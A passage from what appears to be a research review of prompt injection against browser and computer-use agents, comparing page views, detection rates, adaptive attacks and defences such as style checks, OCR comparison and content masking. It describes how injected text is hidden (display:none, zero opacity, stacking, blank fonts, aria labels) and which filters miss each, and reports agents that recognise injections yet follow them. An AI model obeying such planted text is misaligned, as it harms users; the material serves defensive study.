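Each view had 1,300 runs, so 1.1% is about 14 responses and 0.2% is two or three.

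Small models account for much of the compliance. The three models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, versus 2.4–3.4% for the groups of larger models. The published totals imply that these three also followed about 26 of the roughly 30 injections that succeeded in the other views. Hardly any injection worked on mid-sized or closed models outside plain text.

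A rate of a few percent still matters when the text stays on a page for a long time, because many agents may read it. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

### Does markup give hidden text away?

Khodayari and colleagues think the markup explains the difference. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or a `display:none` element, which is a reason to distrust it. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other part of the page. Two simpler explanations are that some views may lack the injection and that some inputs may be too long for the model to process.

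Plain text had the highest compliance rate, 3.9%, even though it lacks the headers and comments. The raw response contains every injection, and the HTML contains all except those in the headers, so missing text can't explain their lower rates. The true difference may be larger, because the 3.9% includes injections that plain text couldn't have delivered. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 these were, but if half were missing, the rate for the rest would be 7.8%.

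For its snapshots, the study cites the function that makes Playwright's text snapshots of the accessibility tree, so none of the four views was an image.

The accessibility tree leaves out HTTP headers, comments, most metadata and text under `display:none`. Some versions of Playwright leave out more. GitLink's *chore(breaking): do not include hidden elements in aria snapshot* is a copy of a code change that skips invisible elements at the ends of the tree's branches, such as a button with no width or height. On real pages, Khodayari and colleagues found 851 injections in elements no more than a pixel wide or high. A change like this could remove some of them, but they don't say which Playwright version they used. The 1.1% for snapshots may therefore mean that the models treated the text as untrustworthy, never received it, or a mix of the two.

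Errors are a more serious problem for HTML and raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues attribute them to pages that exceeded some models' context windows. A model that returns no summary can't follow an injection, but errors don't explain the whole difference. If all the failed runs had instead followed the injection 8.0% of the time, the rate for small models on plain text, compliance would be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still below 3.9%.

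The markup explanation is therefore plausible but untested. Page length might also matter, even if it doesn't cause errors, because a single sentence may have less influence in a long HTML page. A direct test would keep the length the same and change only the markup, for example by putting the same sentence first in a visible paragraph and then in a `display:none` one.

### Detection when every view contains the injection

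Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, avoided the problem of missing text. They built 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot. Most of the injections (32,187) are from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest are from an earlier collection called BrowseSafe. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

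To protect privacy, the team had a model rewrite the page around each injection, leaving the injection's wording unchanged. Another model then checked that the injection appeared in all four views. If it didn't, the team moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again. They dropped any pair that still failed after three attempts.

The team moved or discarded any injection that was missing from either view, so the study compares how well models read and judge the same text in different forms. It can't show which hiding methods reach which view. The collection labels 586 injections as hidden text and 246 as HTML comments, but a comment can't appear in a screenshot, so the labels probably describe where the injection was before the team moved it.

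Sixteen models classified 18,350 test pages in each of the three text views, and four image-capable models classified the screenshots. Half the pages contained an injection. The table gives the approximate share of injections each image-capable model caught, calculated from its published accuracy, followed by the share of clean pages it wrongly flagged.

| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
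|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 46% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 26% | 83% / 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 67% | 94% / 69% | 98% / 71% | 64% / 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48% | 72% / 29% | 90% / 39% | 25% / 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 23% / 12% |

All three models with results for both screenshots and text caught fewer injections in screenshots than in any text view. The drop was modest for Flash-Lite, but GPT-5.4 nano missed three quarters of the injections in screenshots. Haiku's drop is partly because it flagged content less readily overall, since its false alarms also fell by about half. The models received each screenshot as a series of tiles, so shrinking tall images is probably not the main cause of the lower detection rates.

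These are small, inexpensive models, and the study has no screenshot results for the strongest models. On text, GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of catches and false alarms among the sixteen models. It caught about 96–97% of injections in all three text views and wrongly flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4–5% of clean pages but caught about 77–80% of injections.

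For other models, the view changed both their ranking and the kinds of injection they detected. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but worse on Markdown and the accessibility tree. Detection fell by 14–16 percentage points in Markdown for some subtler injections, such as those that assign the agent a new role or describe a supposed new tool. It fell by only about 4 points for explicit instructions to ignore earlier ones.

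Better detection in HTML gives some support to the idea that markup helps models recognise an injection, since the injected text was present in every view and Markdown keeps little of the markup. But GPT-5.4 nano and Flash-Lite also flagged many more clean pages in HTML, so part of their better detection comes from a greater tendency to flag pages.

Models can also catch an injection in one view and miss it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of injections in its best text view and 87.7% when a flag in any of its three text views counted as a catch. The same rule added 9.4 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1. It also produces more false alarms. GPT-OSS flagged 35% of clean pages from the accessibility tree alone, so the combined rule would flag at least that many.

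### Models that flag an injection and follow it anyway

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model that recognises an injection will ignore it during a task. They gave fifteen of the models a user's request, a page containing an injection, and simulated tools for opening addresses, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes. They instructed each model to finish the work without asking for confirmation, then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether it had followed the injection.

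The judge counted any movement towards the planted instruction, including an attempted action that had no effect or a change of tone requested only in the injection.

By this definition, the models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, or at least 8% of trials. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the page in the separate detection test on the Markdown view. That is close to the rate for all injected pages in Markdown, which was about 78% across the fifteen models, by a rough average of the published results. Whether a model could flag an injection is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would follow it, although combining such different models could hide a stronger link within some of them.

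The models differed widely:

| Model | Pages where it flagged the injection and also followed it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |

The figures exclude refusals, which matters most for Fable 5.1 because it refused to classify more than a quarter of the pages. Llama 3.1 8B both missed the injection and followed it on 19% of pages.

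Khodayari and colleagues looked for responses in which a model both recognized an injection and complied with it. They found only six among the about 81 cases of compliance. In one, the model pointed out the injection but still switched to German as instructed.

The difference between six in 81 and 74% probably comes from how the two studies measured recognition. Chen and colleagues asked models directly whether the page contained an injection, while Khodayari and colleagues asked for a summary and noted whether the model mentioned an injection unprompted. Closed models mentioned one in 25% of runs, mid-sized models in 21%, large open models in 14% and small models in 5%. Models that can recognise injections when asked evidently don't always report them during other work.

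### When the attacker can revise the text

An injection on a website usually doesn't change in response to the agents that read it, but Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker that learns from each failure. They used 1,024 tasks and seven agents, starting with the original injection in a sandbox, a closed test environment with its own files and messages. After each failed attempt, one model analyzed the failure and another revised the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

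Under this test's stricter standard, an attack succeeded only if the agent fully met a goal the team had set in advance. Some goals required only a change in the agent's answer, while others required an action, such as altering a file or sending a message.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Goals that needed only an answer | Goals that needed an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
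| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last two columns are also rates after up to 64 attempts. It was much harder to make Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 take an action than to make them say something.

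Sonnet 5's results also show how much the definition of success matters. The model followed injections on at least 19.7% of pages when any movement towards them counted, but the original injections fully succeeded in only 2.1% of tasks here. The two set-ups differ in other ways too.

The high rates apply to a determined attacker with good information, who can see how the agent responded and start again from the same point. A task counts as a success if any of 64 attempts works. Someone who plants text on a website can't retry like this on a stranger's agent, but could practise on their own copy of the same product. The team developed the attacks separately for each agent, so the results don't show how well a revised injection transfers to another agent. Even so, the search succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks (28%), so some tasks were vulnerable whichever model the agent used.

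The low rates for text found on the open web therefore reflect how little effort went into most of it, not how well current models would resist text that an attacker had tested and improved.

### Visible text in browser-use and computer-use agents

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of agent on their own copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. They put malicious instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. The instructions were visible on the screen and also in the HTML, so they could reach either kind of agent.

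Anthropic's computer-use agent worked from screenshots and had full control of a computer. The browser-use agents ran on Browser Use and couldn't access the local machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model in both groups. The table shows how often it attempted the planted task and, after the slash, how often it completed the task.

| Site | Computer-use agent | Browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
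| Amazon | 48% / 32% | 100% / 100% |
| Booking.com | 59% / 37% | 100% / 98% |
| BBC News | 19% / 17% | 100% / 97% |
| Messenger | 59% / 46% | 23% / 17% |
| Email | 39% / 37% | 42% / 37% |

The browser-use agent nearly always followed the pop-up's instructions on the first three sites. The other five browser-use models attempted the planted task on those sites in 95–100% of cases. However, the computer-use agent did worse than the browser-use agent on Messenger, and the two differed little on email.

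The view alone can't explain this pattern, because the two agents had different tools and test cases, and many of the computer-use tasks involved local files or commands. Anthropic's agent also had extra defences against prompt injection. The text was visible, as in AdaptiveVPI, so the comparison provides no evidence about hiding methods.

How often the agents noticed an attack also varied by model and site. On Booking.com, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised and ignored 64% of attacks, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On email, both recognised fewer than 16%. Cao and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious when an instruction looks out of place, as a pop-up does on a news site.

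The user's request also made a large difference. On the email service, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 97% of the time when the user asked it to reply to messages, but only 17% of the time when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something is more plausible if the agent is already writing emails. Khodayari and colleagues tested only summaries, so their results may understate the rates for agents that write, buy or book.

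All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist such text.

### Attack rates in system cards

Developers publish more recent figures in system cards, the documents released with new models to describe how they were tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on attacks against coding, computer use and browser use.

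Attack success rates can differ widely between kinds of work. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

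Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. Safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reported further gains in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

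A result of zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% across similar scenarios, and it doesn't cover everything an attacker might try.

Comparing the 0% for browser use with the 78.6% for a graphical interface gives almost no evidence about which view is safer, because the figures are for different models and the tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts. "Browser use" is also a type of work that can involve more than one view, since Anthropic's extension can switch between them.

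### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have varied only the view, with the same model, user task and hidden text, while also checking that the text reached the model each time. Khodayari and colleagues came closest, but they didn't report which injections were present in which view, and they didn't use screenshots. Chen and colleagues made sure the text was present in every view, so hiding couldn't affect which views it reached, and they compared how often agents followed the text in each other view only with the Markdown results.

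Most hiding methods keep text such as LANTERN out of the screenshot, so no experiment is needed to show that it can't influence an agent that works only from screenshots. It is less clear how agents respond to text that can reach a model in any view, such as THISTLE and SPARROW. To test this, a researcher could replace those words with a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the answer with a particular word, and give the same model the page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. A separate run would first check whether the model could read the instruction back in each view. Counting how often the model obeyed in the views where it could read the text would show whether it follows faint or tiny print less often in an image than as ordinary characters.

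## Defences that compare what is written with what is shown

Some defences look for differences between an agent's input and the user's screen rather than for malicious wording. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) calls the principle "Visual Consistency": an agent should reason only over text that its user could see in an ordinary browser. Developers can enforce this by checking the styles the browser has computed for each piece of text, by reading the rendered page with character-recognition software and comparing the result with the DOM, or by giving the agent only pixels.

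### Checking computed styles

Lan and Kaul of eBay built a three-layer system. The first layer runs in the browser and looks for hidden text. The second, a language model on a server, looks for manipulative wording and plans the agent's actions. The third checks each network request against a list of approved sites and against what the user asked for.

As Lan and Kaul describe it, the first layer blocks text that meets any of three conditions:

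1. its opacity is below 0.1;
2. its font size is about zero;
3. its position is outside the browser window.

They exempt `aria-label` attributes and text that is merely further down the page. A single match stops the whole request, so nothing from the page reaches the server.

The algorithm they publish is narrower. For each piece of text on the page, it tests only the opacity and font size of the element immediately around it. If the text passes, the algorithm uses Gemini Nano, a small model built into Chrome, to check whether it is malicious. The prototype also looks up `display` and `z-index` (the property that controls which elements lie on top of others), but the published algorithm tests neither. On the kettle page, its style tests would stop LANTERN and perhaps PEBBLE, depending on how close to zero a font size has to be to fail. They would miss QUARTZ, which is hidden with `display:none`,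 and the three methods that Khodayari and colleagues found most often on real pages.

Lan and Kaul tested the system on 1,000 samples: 322 ordinary tasks, 240 visual attacks that hid text with CSS, 250 manipulative prompts and 188 requests for harmful actions. The first layer intercepted 89 attacks. That is 13.1% of the 677 attacks in their results, though they describe it as 13.1% of the samples. The share of visual attacks intercepted is more informative. The paper doesn't report it, but its figures imply about 37% (89 of 240).

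Stacking order probably explains part of the shortfall. Lan and Kaul give `opacity:0` and `z-index:-1` as examples of how they hid the text, and `z-index:-1` can put text behind another element, which neither style test would detect. If they had used the two methods equally often, stacking order would account for 120 of the 151 misses. They give no results by method, so this remains a guess. The filter also reads only the nearest element's style, so, like Browser Use's newer code, it misses text inside a transparent outer box. Gemini Nano should have had a chance to catch whatever passed the style tests. But the layer took an average of 0.06 milliseconds, far too short for a language model to answer, so the model probably played little part.

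The other two layers stopped nearly all the visual attacks that the first one missed. Only six attacks of any kind (0.9%) got past all three.

The main advantage of a style check is speed. Its false-alarm rate is unclear, because Lan and Kaul report a rate only for the third layer, which blocked 1.7% of ordinary tasks. A drop-down menu that fades in from zero opacity would fail the first test, and the filter would then block a legitimate page.

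A style check can be much more thorough. To classify the injections in their study, Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to finish, and tested for missing boxes, clipping, tiny type, low contrast, covering and stacking order. An agent could run the same tests with a shorter wait, but it would still have to choose a contrast limit, and the study's limit of 4.5 would discard a lot of text that people can read.

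Even a complete set of style tests can miss text hidden with a custom font. A font file determines the shape drawn for each character, so an attacker can supply one that draws every letter as a blank. The text then has an ordinary size, colour and position but is invisible.

### Reading the rendered page

Comparing the text with a picture of the page catches the blank font too, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the words. *PhantomLint* describes a tool that Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne built on this idea, for both web pages and PDFs. On a web page, it works in four steps:

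1. It searches each piece of text in the DOM for passages that resemble ten known phrases, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions or to recommend a job candidate.
2. For each match, it works out which rectangle of the page the text occupies and cuts that rectangle out of a picture of the page.
3. It runs Tesseract, an open-source character-recognition program, on the cut-out.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the DOM text but missing from the picture.

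The marker words aren't instructions, so the tool would ignore them at the first step. If it compared them anyway, it would find seven missing from the picture: QUARTZ, WALRUS, LANTERN, TURNIP, MAGPIE, PEBBLE and ORCHID. THISTLE needs an extra step because Tesseract can read letters that differ from a white background by a single level out of 255. The tool blurs low-contrast areas first so that Tesseract misses roughly what a person would.

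The comparison misses two words, VIOLIN and CACTUS. The tool checks the page's text but not its attributes, where VIOLIN is. It also searches only for words that are in the DOM but missing from the picture, whereas CACTUS is in the picture but not in the DOM.

Murray first tried the tool on 26 made-up documents, ten of them web pages, which covered nine ways of hiding text. It found the hidden prompt in every one. It also found the prompts in all 113 real documents that contained hidden ones, 24 of them web pages, and did not flag six documents whose prompts were visible. However, Murray had collected most of the real documents by searching for known phrases, several of which closely match phrases on the tool's own list. The results are therefore good evidence that the comparison works, but weak evidence that the first step would recognise unfamiliar wording.

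To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on all 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three (0.092%), because Tesseract misread non-English characters in two and a passage in deliberately tiny type in the third. SPARROW could cause the same kind of error. These papers were PDFs with fairly uniform layouts, so the rate could be quite different on ordinary web pages, which have menus, adverts and animations.

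The tool is also slow. On a 2021 laptop, it averaged 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the other collection. Du and colleagues cite research in which delays over four seconds made agents noticeably worse to use. An agent may open dozens of pages during one task.

Legitimate pages can also fail the comparison, such as the sites in *WebFovea* that disguise numbers with custom fonts. The WebFovea agent's text-reading tool keeps the mismatched passages but replaces each disguised character with a question mark and reports how many it replaced, as a signal for the model to check the image.

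### Giving the agent only pixels

An agent that receives only screenshots needs no filter for text that never appears in them. Using only screenshots is the simplest of the three options and the only one that addresses VIOLIN. It does not address CACTUS, SPARROW or THISTLE. THISTLE is the kind of faint text that phone users overlooked in the tests by Li and colleagues.

| Marker word | Style tests in the Cognitive Firewall's algorithm | Comparison with character recognition | Pixels only |
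|---|---|---|---|
| QUARTZ, WALRUS, TURNIP, MAGPIE, ORCHID | Missed | Caught | Not in the image |
| LANTERN | Caught | Caught | Not in the image |
| PEBBLE | Depends on the cut-off | Caught | Not readable |
| THISTLE | Missed | Probably caught, after blurring | Probably readable by large recent models |
| SPARROW (visible) | Let through | Possible false alarm | Let through |
| VIOLIN | Exempt | Not examined | Not in the image |
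| CACTUS (visible) | Not examined | Not examined | Let through |

*Building Browser Agents* reports that agents that rely on screenshots struggle with dense pages and overlapping layers. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found similar limits with an agent that operates a whole computer. They added the DOM back as a second source because it located elements more precisely and revealed small ones that were easy to miss in the image. But restoring the DOM can also expose the agent to the hidden text again.

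### When honest pages hide text

The main objection to the visibility rule is that ordinary sites routinely hide text. They collapse menus, include unseen labels for screen-reader users and put most of an article below the visible part of the page. A filter that treats hidden text as an attack would constantly interrupt legitimate tasks.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for text that the site doesn't display but that an agent would receive in the raw Markdown. Even excluding the markers that automated tools routinely insert, 4.9 million items (3.4%) contained hidden text, nearly all in HTML comments. A defence that flagged every such item would flag about one in 29. Web pages probably contain hidden text more often, because they have menus and pop-up panels, which GitHub comments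 lack.

Text below the visible part of the page is the easiest case to handle. The rule concerns what a user *could* see, including by scrolling, so a filter can allow anything within the page's scrollable area and still reject TURNIP, which scrolling cannot reveal.

Menus and folded panels can be handled similarly. If the software leaves out their hidden text without raising an alarm, the agent can open the menu or panel as a person would and read the page again. This takes an extra step, and the agent may not realise that the menu or panel contains what it needs.

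Screen-reader labels are harder to filter because sighted users never see them. Lan and Kaul exempt `aria-label`, which keeps icon buttons usable but lets VIOLIN through. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that an attacker can use such a label to change what a button appears to be to the agent alone. A stricter filter could keep a label only if the control has no visible text. That would remove VIOLIN, since the button already shows "Add to basket", but an attacker could put the same word in the label of a button that shows only an icon.

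The rule also assumes a sighted user. A screen reader would read VIOLIN aloud but not CACTUS, so a filter based on the screen would keep the wrong words for a blind user.

Murray answers the objection by raising an alarm only when text is both hidden and suspicious. Neither a folded menu nor an article that openly discusses prompt injection should trigger the tool, because the menu isn't suspicious and the article isn't hidden. Requiring both conditions probably explains much of the tool's low false-alarm rate, but it also means the defence again depends on recognising malicious wording, which the visibility rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

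### Why visible injections pass

If an attacker puts an instruction in visible text, the DOM and the screenshot contain the same words. Neither a style check nor a comparison of the two will detect the instruction, and an agent that works only from pixels will still receive it.

The pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues designed for AdaptiveVPI show that an attacker needs to hide very little. One welcomes the user back and suggests signing in to see saved searches and member prices. Its button reads "Continue", and clicking it can download a file. Many honest sites use the same wording. Only the button's destination is hidden, but honest buttons don't display theirs either, so a filter can't treat a hidden destination as a warning sign.

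In follow-up tests, Lan and Kaul ran 300 attacks designed by someone who knew how the system worked, such as harmful requests in polite business language. The visibility layer stopped none of them, while the other two layers stopped 298.

A user may also not be looking when a visible pop-up appears. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that browsers' security checks assume that a person sees each page and performs each action. People use agents so that they don't have to do this themselves.

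### Detectors that examine screenshots

The visibility rule misses visible injections, so some researchers look for signs of an attack in the screenshot itself. Du and colleagues' SnapGuard combines two tests. The first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image, because the team found manipulated images tend to be unusually smooth. The second extracts the text with Tesseract and searches it for wording that prompts an action, such as an invitation to click a link or a request for a password.

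To find faint text, SnapGuard reads the screenshot twice, the second time after changing every pixel with a brightness *x* above 240 out of 255 to 255 − *x*. Letters at 235 on a white background stay at 235 while the background drops to 0, so they stand out. THISTLE's letters are at 243, so they drop to 12 and remain only 12 levels from the background. Inverting doesn't help there, though Tesseract might read the word anyway.

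Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with GPT-4o, which they simply asked whether each image contained an attack. The table shows the share of images that each one flagged:

| Images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EIA's planted form fields | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Planted forum posts and issue reports (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser-use and computer-use sets | 82% and 81% | 89% and 93% |
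| WebInject's pixel changes | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product photos, on their own | 75% | 4% |
| Altered product photos, within a screenshot | 13% | 0% |
| Honest pictures | 4% | 0% |
| Honest screenshots | 14% | 0% |

SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and GPT-4o caught 55%, averaged over the eight kinds of attack. SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o. However, SnapGuard also raised false alarms on 14% of benign screenshots, which would be hard to tolerate in practice. At that rate, an agent that visited ten benign pages would have about a 78% chance of at least one interruption, if the errors were independent.

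The images come from a test collection described in *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares twelve detectors. Its results for GPT-4o are similar. GPT-4o caught 75–94% of attacks that visibly changed the page and none of WebInject's, which people can't see. Counting a flag from any image detector as a detection caught 50% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless images. Requiring a majority of the detectors to agree removed the false alarms but caught only about 1% of attacks.

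Text and image detectors often catch different attacks. GPT-4o caught three quarters of the pop-ups in screenshots, while the best text detector caught about 1% of them from their text. Text detectors did better on some of EIA's planted instructions, which Liao and colleagues designed to blend in visually. Combining the two types of detector can therefore help, as Chen and colleagues also found, though it adds false alarms.

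Most of these detectors look for explicit instructions. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the forum posts to suggest the same action without stating it as an instruction, the detection rate of PromptArmor, one of the two best text detectors, fell from 70% to 36%. They also warn that false alarms can add up across a page. The combined text detectors wrongly flagged only 2.5% of honest comments, but pages in their collection average nearly seven comments, so about 15% of honest pages would contain at least one false alarm.

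### Checking a click against the DOM

Foerster and colleagues reversed the usual comparison by using the DOM to check what a model saw in a screenshot. In their design, one model writes a complete plan before the agent looks at any page. A second model then looks at the screen to find the buttons the plan mentions. A malicious page can't add steps to the plan, but it can trick the second model into clicking the wrong thing.

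In one test, a separate model compared each click an agent proposed with the DOM. The test used adverts made to look like cookie notices, which an agent's plan nearly always has to handle. The check worked on simple Google banners because the DOM marks the area as an advertisement and the attacker can change only the picture and the link. It failed on HTML5 banners, where the advertiser supplies the markup, because the fake notice replaced the advertisement label in what the checking model received.

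In another attack, the team altered a banner's pixels so that the second model clicked the wrong link and gave a plausible reason. This got past both the DOM check and a check by an independent model, even though the team had set the defence to accept many false alarms. Adding the independent model also raised the system's token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an undefended agent. Comparing two views helps only if the attacker can't make them agree, and someone who controls an advert's code can often change both.

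### Masking content by its source

Another approach is to filter text by who wrote it, regardless of whether it is visible. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews, comments, adverts and other outside content with labelled placeholders before the agent receives the page. This removes both visible and hidden injections, as long as they are in a masked region.

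If the agent needs something from a masked review, it sends a question to a separate model that can read the review. That model may answer only with true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't pass on a planted instruction. It can still give a false answer, for example if one review leads it to report that the product is excellent. If a task needs free text, such as a contributor's name, the user must approve the answer first.

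The team tested the method on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, with twelve attack goals. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. When one element was wrongly marked as trusted, the rate rose to 6%, about the same as with the warning alone. Agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. On the team's own test sites, the typical cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times the original.

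Someone also has to decide what to mask, which took 15 to 30 handwritten rules for each site. A language model given only the page's structure, without its text, did this almost perfectly on Reddit but missed 6% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com and 8% on GitLab.

Iqbal argues that such labels are bound to miss some third-party content, because third-party scripts write directly into a site's own page. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, tracks which script created or changed each element. It shows the model one element at a time, so that an advert's text can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got through, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent, and the method disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The attacks that got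 through could only trigger a request for the user's permission.

Both methods trust the site's owner, so neither would remove an instruction the owner had planted. That is a large gap, since site operators placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. A visibility filter would still catch many of those, because it filters hidden text regardless of who hid it.
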